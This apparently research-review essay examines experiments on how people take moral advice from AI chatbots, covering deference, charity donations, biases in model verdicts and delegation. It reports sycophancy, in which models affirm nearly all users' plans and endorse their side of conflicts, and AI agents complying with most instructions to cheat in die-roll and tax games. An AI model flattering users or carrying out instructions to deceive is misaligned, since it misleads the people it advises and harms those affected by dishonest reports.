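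Krügel's result is harder to reconcile with this, since the bare recommendation also concerned a life-and-death choice. But participants saw only one recommendation, about a well-known type of dilemma, so they had less reason to suspect a fault than people who heard a dozen. Venerina and colleagues also didn't match the length of the two kinds of advice, so a longer message may have had more influence regardless of its content. Their sample was small, and small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them.

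Landes and colleagues chose everyday dilemmas because people are more likely to ask a chatbot about a broken promise than about a runaway trolley. Their results are therefore more relevant to ordinary use but less informative about cases where lives are at stake. People may have no strong view about whether an uncle should lose a bargain, so a small push could be enough to sway them. They may also accept an excuse for keeping $100 when they would not accept one for letting someone die.

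Which advice people accept also seems to depend on the kind of dilemma. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, tested everyday and sacrificial dilemmas. In the everyday ones, both altruistic and egoistic advice changed people's decisions. In the nine sacrificial dilemmas, advice against the sacrifice reliably influenced decisions, while utilitarian advice in favour of it had little effect. AI and human advice were about equally influential in both kinds of dilemma.

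It's also unclear whether people would consider reasons more or less carefully as the stakes rise. They may think harder when a mistake would be worse, so good reasons could matter in a hospital even if they make little difference to the price of a laptop. But Landes and colleagues suggest that people may be especially likely to defer in medical dilemmas, because the details are complicated and the outcomes uncertain. Sacrificial dilemmas can't fully settle the question because their stakes are imaginary.

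### Liking the reasons and being moved by them

In the third study by Landes and colleagues, participants who read good reasons rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy than those who read none, and were more likely to say that its reasons had made them rethink their answer. But their answers didn't change detectably more. This is the clearest sign so far that people can appreciate an adviser's reasons without being persuaded by them, so high ratings for thoughtful advice may not show that it influenced people.

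Wolff found a closer link. People who thought the advice was helpful were more likely to change an earlier decision. But someone who has just changed their mind has a motive to call the advice helpful, so the change may partly explain the rating.

A better test would record people's verdicts first and then vary the recommendation and the reasons separately. It could include weak reasons that sound as fluent as strong ones, since nobody needs to think hard to reject a fortune-telling squirrel. The two explanations predict different results:

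| What people read before answering again | If they defer | If they weigh the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Little change | Little change |
| A recommendation only | They move towards it | They move little |
| Strong reasons, no recommendation | They move little | They move towards the side with better reasons |
| A recommendation with strong reasons | They move as far as with the recommendation alone | They move further than with weak reasons |
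| A recommendation with weak but fluent reasons | They move as far as with the recommendation alone | They move little |

The dilemma should be unfamiliar enough that people couldn't easily think of the reasons themselves. Otherwise a bare recommendation would again be a poor test of deference.

The earlier experiment by Park and colleagues, in which they planted errors in an AI's reasoning, is a partial model for testing whether people weigh the reasons or defer to the adviser. They paired each situation with both possible verdicts, so the quality of the reasoning did not depend on the conclusion. But they didn't ask for people's views beforehand, so they couldn't measure how much those views changed.

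A test of whether people prefer deliberative reasoning would need some strong reasons that weigh both sides. AdviceAI's good reasons all supported selling the laptop at the higher price, including the suggestion that the uncle would admire a smart financial move. If people rated a balanced justification more highly than a one-sided one for the same verdict, that would show they like deliberative reasoning. Only a larger change in their own answers after the balanced justification would show that it had influenced them.

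Researchers could then raise the stakes within the same story. The uncle might want the laptop to watch films in one version and need it to run medical equipment in another. If people respond more to reasons when more depends on the answer, the difference in effect between strong and weak reasons should be larger in the second version.

The researchers could test for deference more directly with a follow-up question. After people had changed their answers, they could reveal that a coin toss had decided which side the chatbot argued for. Someone who had relied on the chatbot's judgment would then have good reason to change back, while someone persuaded by its reasons could keep the new view. The researchers could also change a fact that the reasons depended on. If the uncle had already bought another laptop, a person who had recommended keeping the promise for his sake should now accept selling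 the promised one online, but a person who had only followed the chatbot's recommendation would have to ask it again.

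## Advice before a decision about real money

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants who won the £97 lottery would give up every pound they had promised to the Against Malaria Foundation, whereas people lose no money by changing their minds about an imaginary trolley or somebody else's laptop.

After exclusions, the study had 572 participants. Of these, 423 decided how to split the prize and the others served as human advisers. The deciders who got advice started by naming a provisional amount, discussed it in a live text chat with GPT-5.5 or another participant, and then made their final decision. The other deciders chose without talking to anyone.

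People trusted the AI more than the human advisers (d = 0.92) and rated it as more rational (d = 0.98) and more convincing (d = 0.91). Donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice.

### How strong is the evidence of no effect?

The study may simply have been too small to detect a difference. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

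$$BF_{01} = \frac{\text{probability of the data if there is no difference}}{\text{probability of the data if there is some difference}}$$

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if there is no difference as if there is one. The confidence intervals below are estimates from the published averages and test statistics.

| Comparison | Difference in average donation | 95% confidence interval | Bayes factor for no difference |
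|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice minus no advice | −£4.60 | −£10 to +£1 | 2.4 |
| AI advice minus human advice | −£2.50 | −£8 to +£3 | 5.2 |
| Human advice minus no advice | −£2.10 | −£8 to +£4 | 5.9 |

The evidence is weakest for the comparison between AI advice and no advice. A Bayes factor of 2.4 would raise someone's confidence that there was no effect from 50% to about 70%.

The result also depends on the effect size assumed under "some difference". The researchers used a standard setting that gives even odds that the true effect is larger than 0.71 in either direction, which would be a very large effect for a four-minute chat. The observed difference between AI advice and no advice was about 0.19. If the alternative hypothesis instead assumes small effects, typically around 0.2, the same data slightly favour a difference, by about 1.3 to 1. The Bayes factors are therefore good evidence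 against a large effect but provide little evidence either way about a small one.

If talking to the AI did reduce donations by £4.60, or 15%, even that small effect would add up to a lot of money across millions of users. The experiment gives stronger evidence against a large increase, since it makes a rise of much more than £1 unlikely.

The group without advice did not name a provisional amount. Naming an amount may make people stick to it, which could have hidden some of the advice's effect. The provisional amounts accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in final donations.

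### What the advisers recommended

Advice can't change a decision much if it recommends what people were going to do anyway. Maier and colleagues used an AI model to code the chats and found that GPT-5.5 affirmed the person's plan in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. These figures include implicit approval, such as building on the plan without questioning it. GPT-5.5 never openly challenged a plan, and human advisers did so in only 3% of chats.

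When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to the people it was advising. This isn't necessarily flattery, since someone who would give away the whole prize might reasonably recommend less to a person who needs the money. Still, a model's own answer to a dilemma can be a poor predictor of what it will advise a user to do.

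The similar suggestions help explain why the AI and human groups gave similar amounts, but not why people who talked to the AI gave about £11 less than it typically suggested. But the AI named an amount in only 64% of chats, so many people had no figure to follow.

### Reasoning, effort or agreement

The AI could have earned its high ratings by reasoning well, seeming to try harder, or agreeing with people. Its chats differed from the human advisers' in all three respects. The AI's odds of justifying its recommendation were about ten times as high. It also wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and more often shared facts about the charity. Some human advisers contributed very little. The researchers give the example of "yes exactly", a reply to someone who had just said they knew nothing about the charity.

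Among people who talked to the AI, trust correlated at 0.80 with how rational they thought it was, but at only 0.22 with how much they thought it agreed with them. The pattern was similar for human advisers (0.84 and 0.38). These correlations may overstate how much people reward reasoning, because the trust and rationality ratings overlap. The first measured whether people thought the adviser was competent and the second whether they thought its judgment was reasonable, so anyone with a good general impression would score it highly on both. Agreement could also explain less of the variation in trust among the AI's users, because the AI affirmed nearly all of them.

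In one of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. They trusted the AI more when it endorsed their actions, by about 0.44 points on a seven-point scale.

This allows a rough estimate of how much agreement contributed to trust in the donation experiment. The AI affirmed people's plans 40 percentage points more often than human advisers did, so if affirmation had the same effect there, it would add

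$$0.40 \times 0.44 \approx 0.18 \text{ points}$$

The actual gap in trust was 1.29 points, so agreement would account for about a seventh of it. That may be an overestimate, because the less agreeable AI in Cheng's experiment criticised people, while the human advisers who didn't affirm a plan were mostly neutral. The two teams also measured trust differently. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the AI's advantage came from something other than agreement.

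Reasoning and effort are harder to separate, because the adviser that gave more reasons also wrote far more. The researchers could have tested them separately by asking the AI to justify its advice in 65 words, or to write 525 friendly words without giving any reasons. As it is, the experiment shows that people placed more trust in a well-informed chatbot that wrote a lot than in a stranger who wrote little.

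Whatever earned the AI its ratings did not detectably change how much people donated. People whose adviser justified a recommendation, shared facts or named an amount did not change their provisional donation significantly more than others did. These results are correlational and count changes in either direction, but they give no sign that the advisers' reasons persuaded anyone.

### Human advisers who seemed like chatbots

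The researchers promised participants that the study involved no deception. Everyone who talked to the AI believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it was a person. Only 60% of the human advisers thought they were advising a human.

About a third of the "human advice" group thought their advice came from a machine, which blurs the comparison. Maier and colleagues repeated the main analyses, keeping only the people in that group who believed their adviser was human. The AI still got much higher ratings, and donations still did not differ. In the full sample, people said the AI's advice had changed their minds slightly more than the human advice had, but this difference was no longer significant in the smaller sample.

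This check can't remove every problem. People may have decided their adviser was human because its replies were short or careless, and the smaller group would then contain some of the worst advice. Someone who doesn't believe the researchers about the adviser may also not believe them about the lottery.

### Advice that gives people an excuse

Advice that pushes people in a particular direction can change paid decisions. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. One in ten would be selected for payment and earn 50p for each point they reported, up to £3. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports should average 3.5.

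Before reporting, most participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other participants wrote some of this advice, and GPT-J, an open-source language model trained on their texts, generated the rest. The table shows the average reports from people who did not know whether a person or GPT-J wrote their advice.

| Advice | Written by AI | Written by a human |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
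| Encouraged lying | 4.59 | 4.58 |

People who got no advice reported an average of 3.98, so they were already lying somewhat. Advice to lie raised the average further, while advice to be honest made no detectable difference. The comparison is slightly biased against the honest advice, which could have lowered the average by at most 0.48, to the 3.5 expected if everyone told the truth. The experiment can't rule out that it lowered the average by about 0.3.

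Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie did not weaken its effect. The average report was 4.61 when people were told the source and 4.59 when they were not. Given the margin of error, disclosure could still have changed the average, but by less than half as much as the advice itself did.

Leib and colleagues suggest that people use such advice to justify doing what earns them more money. Participants who had read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those who had read advice to be honest (28). In the laptop dilemma, a recommendation to take the extra money may likewise have made people feel justified in taking it. Advice to be honest gives someone who is tempted to cheat no such justification.

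*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether other people also accept advice as an excuse for selfishness. Participants chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Others then decided whether to punish them. Selfish people got milder punishments if their adviser had recommended selfishness, and harsher ones if they had ignored advice to be generous. Evaluators held selfish people more responsible for following an AI than for following a human, but did not punish them more.

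A live chatbot can also influence people's choices. Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024), in *AI Advice and Cooperation*, had people chat with GPT-4o for four minutes before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote one of the options. Among players who didn't know this, a chatbot that promoted defection reduced cooperation. Players who knew about the bias were influenced too.

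The informed players may have been responding to what they expected their partner to do, rather than deferring blindly to the chatbot. They knew that their partner had also talked to a chatbot with the same bias. Someone who wants to cooperate only with a cooperative partner has good reason to consider what the partner has been told, even without trusting the chatbot.

These results fit with Maier's if influence depends more on what the adviser recommends than on how much people trust it. GPT-5.5 was free to agree with each person's plan and did so, while the advisers in the other experiments all had a particular position to argue for.

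### When human advice did more

In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026), participants played three games for small sums, including one in which a player decides how much of 100 tokens to give to someone else. Both AI and human advice made people more cooperative or generous, but human advice had a larger effect. People also preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it.

This preference is the opposite of the one in Maier's experiment, perhaps because Babin and Chauhan's players chose a source before reading any advice, while Maier's participants rated advisers after a conversation. The human adviser in Babin and Chauhan's experiment had also just played the same game, which is a good reason to ask that person, whereas Maier's human advisers had no special experience.

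The AI and human advice also differed in content. The supplement to the 2024 version of *Chatbot or Humanaut?* includes the AI's advice for the giving game. That advice lists fairness, self-interest and altruism as considerations, points out that the player could be generous, selfish or somewhere in between, and adds that there is "no right or wrong answer". Human advice was more specific and appealed more to social norms. The AI's advice was arguably more deliberative, since it set out several considerations, but it left people to decide for themselves.

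This may suggest that a list of considerations changes behaviour less than a clear recommendation does, but the effects of source, style and verdict can't be separated because all three varied together. In the versions where players chose their source, those who picked a human may also have been more cooperative from the start. Only the version that assigned advice at random avoids this problem.

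### Trust and the willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues studied a decision that involves pride rather than money: whether to repair a relationship after a conflict. People who discussed their conflict with the AI that endorsed them felt more strongly that they had been right than people who talked to the disapproving AI, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

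The effects were larger in two experiments where people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In one, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the writer more and thought the reply was better, but it had no detectably greater effect on their judgment or willingness to make amends. Maier also found that greater trust need not bring greater influence, though in that case people trusted an AI more than a human.

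Cheng's experiments had no neutral adviser, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. The main outcome was what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

The researchers also found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Maier and colleagues object that most of the human replies came from Reddit, where people expect an argument. In their own study, the human advisers were ordinary participants in a private chat, and the AI was still much more agreeable.

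### How much was at stake

The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with the deaths in a trolley problem. Babin and Chauhan's players could earn a bonus of at most $1.50. Adding one point to a die roll was worth 5p on average, because the chance of payment was one in ten. Even with a £97 prize, promising another £10 to charity would cost a participant only about 2p on average if one of the 423 decision-makers won it.

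However, people did value the £97. On average they kept about 70% of it, whereas GPT-5.5, which had no use for the money, gave it all away. The main advantage of real consequences, even small ones, is that they can show whether people will use advice as an excuse. An imaginary trolley dilemma can't show this because it gives people nothing to gain from the wrong answer. Leib and colleagues note that people who lie about die rolls are more likely to dodge fares and miss work without a reason, so cheating for small sums has some connection to ordinary life.

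Larger stakes are hard to create in a laboratory, but they are present when people ask about their own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o, most of them about a personal problem. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice. So did 60% of a comparison group who had talked only about their hobbies, which suggests that many people will report following almost any advice.

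Luettgau and colleagues used AI to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People said they had followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the rate did not fall significantly as the stakes rose. The researchers conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the stakes. But people with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, at 62%, so they may have been somewhat more careful when more was at risk. The AI rated very little of the advice as very high-stakes, and most of the problems were fairly minor.

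Following the advice brought no clear benefit. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a personal problem were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but this was equally true of the hobby group. Someone who is ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the chatbot tells them.

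## What the evidence implies for handing ethical decisions to AI

Someone who acts on a chatbot's advice has not agreed to let it decide. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* and in Bigman and Gray's study of a child's operation, people were much more willing to let a machine advise than to let it decide. So the experiments on advice can't settle whether a hospital or a care home should let software make ethical decisions. Answering that question requires evidence about people who hand a decision over, and a way to tell whether the machine's judgment is good.

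### Enforcing a rule and choosing one

The software that flags wrong doses in Dana's care home only enforces its owners' rule. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) call this kind of arrangement moral compliance, and ran five experiments on it for *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*

In the first four studies, participants read about a company that had put either an AI system called Evalu8 or a human executive in charge of checking its ethical standards, such as the treatment of factory workers. People responded somewhat better when the company used the AI, whether it sold shoes, milk, T-shirts or banking services. Their intention to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive (d = 0.26). The gap was widest for the bank (5.24 against 4.21, d = 0.73).

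Participants in the bank study also thought the AI had fewer ulterior motives than the human. They had good reason to suspect the human, because the stories mentioned financial incentives to cut corners, usually that the company paid its executives according to its profits. An executive whose bonus shrinks when he reports a supplier has a motive to stay silent. The results may therefore reflect concern about conflicts of interest more than attitudes toward machines, and an independent human inspector might have done as well as Evalu8.

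The fourth experiment tested this explanation by telling some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If motives explained the AI's advantage, this news should have removed it, but the gap in buying intentions stayed at about 0.3 points. The test was inconclusive, however, because participants still thought the AI had fewer ulterior motives than the executive.

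The fifth experiment compared enforcing rules with making them. Half of 302 Americans read that a clothing company had adopted outside standards on labour and needed someone to apply them. The others read that the company had no standards yet and needed someone to decide on some. Participants used a slider to show whether an AI called Evalu8 or a man called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, with 100 meaning complete preference for the AI. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published standard deviations.

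| Role | Average preference for AI | 95% confidence interval | Cited AI's lack of ulterior motives | Said that moral matters need a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing existing rules | 46.9 | 41 to 53 | 35% | 33% |
| Deciding what the rules should be | 34.5 | 29 to 40 | 18% | 52% |

People were more open to AI as an enforcer than as a decision-maker, but they did not prefer it to Everett even in that role. Its earlier lead may have disappeared because the story no longer gave the human a personal bonus to protect, or because participants now compared the two candidates directly. Opinions about enforcement were also divided. The answers had a standard deviation of 38, compared with about 29 if they had been spread evenly along the slider, so many people must have chosen positions near one end or the other.

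Some people object to using AI for reasons that a lower error rate would not address. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether companies should develop various AI applications, from a lawyer to a meal planner. Those who rejected an application were more likely than those who accepted it to argue from a rule, for instance that some jobs need a human being.

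### What people do when they delegate

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people behave when they hand over a choice of their own, which opinions about an imaginary clothing company don't show. Their die-roll game resembled the one Leib and colleagues used. Participants earned one to six cents for each of ten rolls, depending on the number reported. Some of the 597 Americans in the first study reported the rolls themselves, while the rest had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

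| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Picked a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a person has to tell the machine to report a die roll of two as a six, but with the dial they can ask for profit without specifying any false report. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make dishonesty easier because people don't have to see themselves as having requested it.

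The 15% figure needs some care in interpretation because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would look dishonest six times out of seven. Still, someone who chose a setting halfway between accuracy and profit was asking for some false reports, and the researchers got similar results when they relabelled the dial.

The same thing could happen in a care home. An owner who would never tell a nurse to hide mistakes might tell the software to keep the number of incident reports low and never check how it does so.

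Delegating to a machine can also remove a person who might have refused. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. They didn't request detectably more cheating from machines than from humans in the die-roll game, and requested only slightly more in a game about declaring taxable income. But human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax game.

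The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, so those rates are out of date. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. That finding may be less dated, but somebody has to foresee the particular misdeed in order to ban it.

When delegation was optional, about half the participants delegated, whichever way they had to instruct the machine. In the later studies, participants tried both doing the task themselves and delegating it, and 74% then said they would rather do it themselves in future. These are some of the few direct measures of willingness to delegate a choice with a moral side, but the tasks were dull and the sums at stake were small. People might delegate more readily if the decision were painful and they wanted something else to blame.

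### Is the advice good enough to follow?

Keeping the final decision does little to protect people if the AI's advice is unsound. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several chatbots with people on realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But in other moral dilemmas they showed more omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction over action. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice.

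Training a model to be a chatbot likely causes both biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found the biases in the chatbot version but not in the version without that training. Companies commonly use people's ratings of replies in this training, and Maier told Dolan that such ratings aren't enough to detect these biases. The blind comparisons with Appiah have the same limit, because a reader who sees one answer to one wording can't tell that the opposite wording would have produced the opposite advice. Cheung told 404 Media that people wouldn't uncritically accept advice from a friend who was this inconsistent, but most users don't see the inconsistency because they never ask again with the opposite wording.

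*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend can put it down. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is "Will you have your friend do it?" If a model answers "no", the deer goes on suffering. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects, and the question is "Will you stop your friend?" If the model answers "no", the deer dies. A model that answers "no" to both has chosen inaction each time, but with opposite outcomes.

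Eight mostly small or older models did this in 6% to 55% of the pairs. These rates are higher than for ordinary dilemmas because the researchers selected pairs on which AI personas representing five moral theories disagreed. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also had the opposite problem, choosing to intervene in both versions 23% of the time.

Refusing to act in both cases isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose the care home's system logs errors automatically and Dana could delete the entry. She might think deleting it is worse than failing to write one, even if the log would end up the same. Many moral views distinguish between doing harm and allowing it, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether action or inaction is morally better.

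The yes–no bias is harder to defend but easier to avoid. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas. Most of the models were far newer than those Cheung and colleagues tested. Huang asked about the same action in many ways, such as whether the model approved of it or opposed it, and varied the order of the options and whether the answers were words or letters.

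Every model showed some bias. Each model had about a dozen estimates of bias, so a few would look significant by chance, but the largest were much too big to be chance. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the option with the better overall outcome about 90 percentage points less often when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Reasoning removed most of this gap. In other models, reasoning reduced one bias but left another in place, so a model that deliberates may still be biased.

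When Huang let the models answer in their own words, however, their responses gave a clear decision 97.5% of the time. These decisions closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same actions (a typical correlation of 0.87). The models' judgments were fairly stable, but the yes-or-no format distorted them. Dana would probably get steadier advice by asking "What should I do?" than by asking "Is it wrong to leave this out, yes or no?"

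The person telling the story can still influence an AI's verdict when the question is open. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the same question would change. Telling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%, although the facts were the same. Verdicts were most likely to change when the model had originally found nobody at fault.

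Training a model to be consistent would not necessarily fix this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to give steadier, more direct verdicts, with hedged replies falling from 25.5% to 6.2%. But in about 44% of cases, it still sided with each party to a conflict when that party told the story. It also became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing. If Dana and her colleague each consulted such a model, it could firmly support both of them.

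### Whose values, and whose understanding?

These failures count against current chatbots, but not necessarily against the idea of an AI moral adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) defended that idea in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, before chatbots could do the job. They start by observing that people often fail to meet their own moral standards. For example, someone who cares about animals buys eggs that don't fit that concern because the box shows a meadow, and someone committed to equality lets racial bias distort a judgment.

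Giubilini and Savulescu propose an AI adviser that would ask what the user values, gather the relevant facts, and recommend the option that best fits those values. They model it on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. The adviser's recommendations would depend on the user's own principles ("if these are your principles, you ought to do this"), whereas Firth's observer sets one standard for everyone. It could also rank several options instead of giving only one. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such an adviser would respect and even strengthen people's autonomy.

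The proposal works best when the difficulty is factual. A shopper who relies on software to find out which eggs are free-range has not given up any moral judgment. Dana already has the facts, but her difficulty is that honesty and loyalty conflict. An adviser could ask how much each matters to her, but she may not know until she has decided. Current chatbots also tend to infer a user's values from a few paragraphs, and the evidence on framing shows how easily those paragraphs can mislead the chatbots.

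The philosopher Alison Hills objects to moral deference, whoever the adviser is. She thinks a person should understand why an action is right, and that accepting a verdict isn't enough to provide that understanding. Suppose Dana files the report only because the chatbot told her to. If another colleague leaves the medicine cupboard unlocked next month, she won't know whether the same reasons apply. Landes and colleagues cite Hills for the worry that deference limits moral growth, and mention other philosophers' objections, such as that deference is inauthentic.

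People defer to physicists about states of matter without embarrassment, so Hills's objection depends on morality being different. It probably is different in what we want from each other. We expect a friend to be able to explain why she kept a promise, but not why water boils. Yet if affection for her colleague has clouded Dana's judgment, the residents may be safer if she follows good advice she doesn't fully understand. Understanding mostly benefits Dana and the people she deals with later, while the residents bear the risk of a mistake tonight. Hills's objection is therefore most persuasive when there is time to think and a wrong answer would do little harm to others.

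Landes and colleagues defend a position between these two. A person can treat advice as a set of reasons to examine. It then hardly matters whether the adviser deserves trust, because even a bad adviser can mention something true that the person had overlooked. The person ends up with a view she can explain, so this avoids Hills's objection.

Weighing an AI's reasons before accepting its advice is harder than it sounds. Recommendations given without reasons influenced Landes's own participants. Weighing the reasons is also only a partial check, because a model's stated reasoning may not match its verdict, as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports. A careful reader could notice the mismatch, but can't weigh a consideration the model left out.

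### When advice improves a decision

Simple arithmetic can show how much depends on the adviser and how much on the person. Advice only matters when the two disagree. If *c* is the share of the adviser's corrections that the person follows, and *e* is the share of its errors that the person follows, then

$$\text{final accuracy} = P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{only adviser right}) \times c + P(\text{only person right}) \times (1 - e)$$

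Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an adviser is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 56% of cases, only the adviser in 24%, and only the person in 14%. If the person follows the adviser in 60% of the cases where only the adviser is right, and in 30% of the cases where only the person is right, they will be right in 56 + 24 × 0.6 + 14 × 0.7 = 80.2% of all cases. The table compares this with other ways of using the same adviser, and with an adviser who is right only 60% of the time.

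| How the person uses the advice | Adviser right 80% of the time | Adviser right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% | 70% |
| Always follows it | 80% | 60% |
| Follows 60% of corrections and 60% of errors | 76% | 64% |
| Follows 60% of corrections and 30% of errors | 80.2% | 72.4% |

With the better adviser, careful selection gains almost nothing over total deference, but with the worse one it turns a ten-point loss into a 2.4-point gain. A person can therefore benefit from an adviser whose judgment is poorer than their own if they can tell its good advice from its bad. To benefit at all from the worse adviser, they have to follow its corrections more than about one and a half times as often as its errors.

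People may not be that selective. In Palod and colleagues' experiment on engineering exam problems, participants who saw an AI's full reasoning accepted 76% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the worse adviser would lower the person's accuracy from 70% to about 68%. The comparison is loose because the participants struggled with the problems and often had no answer of their own to abandon. People with firm moral views may be better at resisting bad advice, but they may also resist good advice.

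The assumption of independent mistakes is also optimistic. A sycophantic adviser that always agrees with the user is right exactly when the user is, so it leaves accuracy at 70% and probably makes the user more confident. Even models that don't flatter users may share common human blind spots, because they learned from human writing.

These percentages can't be interpreted without a standard for what is right. One possible standard is the person's own considered judgment, which for Dana is what she would conclude if she had the facts, time to think, and no fear of losing a friend. Researchers could approximate it by asking people again some weeks later, after they had heard the best case for each side. This standard suits Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, but the original advice might still influence the later judgment. A care home might prefer to use professional rules, and could reach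 a different conclusion about the same chatbot.

The formula also weights every mistake equally. An adviser that is right more often could still be worse to rely on if its rare mistakes are fatal. Where stakes vary, each mistake should count in proportion to the harm it would do.

### Design choices and what they cost

Designers can make AI advice more useful by improving the model or by helping people tell its good advice from its bad advice. They can do the second by asking users for their own view before showing any advice. Someone who has written down a reason for reporting an error is better placed to notice when the chatbot's answer leaves it out. But people may stick to whatever they wrote first. A sycophantic model may also agree with the user's view, though the software could avoid this by hiding that view from the model until it has answered.

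Designers could also have the adviser present the best reasons on each side. In Palod's experiment, this slightly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But it takes longer to read, and it can make a clear case look open. The adviser should not, for example, present arguments for ignoring an abused resident.

The order of the reasoning may also matter. Lee and colleagues found that omission bias fell when a model stated a general principle before answering, and rose when it gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. They suspect that once a model leans towards inaction, its further reasoning tends to justify inaction. Part of the improvement came from models choosing to act in both versions of a dilemma, so stating a principle first didn't simply remove the bias. Even so, designers who want deliberation should probably ask for the considerations first and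 the verdict last.

A chatbot could also show when a verdict is shaky, which current ones often fail to do. Asking a model how sure it is may not help much if it sounds equally confident about shaky and firm verdicts. The software could instead ask the question several times, retell the story from the other person's point of view, and report whether the verdict changes. van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models were more likely to change their verdicts when a case was reworded if they also gave inconsistent verdicts when the same wording was repeated, so simply repeating the question gives some warning. These checks multiply the computation needed for each answer, and users might mistake a stable verdict for a correct one.

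Disclosing that advice came from an AI has a modest measured effect on which advice people prefer. It doesn't help them judge whether the advice is sound, and it may lead some of them to discount good advice. The main reason to disclose is that people are entitled to know whom or what they are consulting. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure, from August 2026, that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. The duty doesn't apply to a friend who pastes a chatbot's reply into a private message.

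An organisation can also keep a named person answerable for each decision. That person can refuse, which Köbis's machine agents did far less often than the human ones, and the people affected have someone to question. But a manager who approves two hundred of the software's verdicts a day is answerable for decisions she hasn't really made. If an organisation always follows the software's advice, it has in practice delegated the decision, even if a human formally approves it. EU data protection rules already restrict fully automated decisions with serious effects, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

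Köbis and colleagues recommend that people always have the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default, and that designers avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. The care home would then write "log every dose that departs from the prescription" instead of setting a target for incident reports. Rules take longer to write and will miss cases nobody thought of. The software could pass those cases to the manager on duty, who would record her own reasons before seeing its recommendation. That would add some minutes to a night shift, so the home would have to decide which errors are serious enough to justify it.
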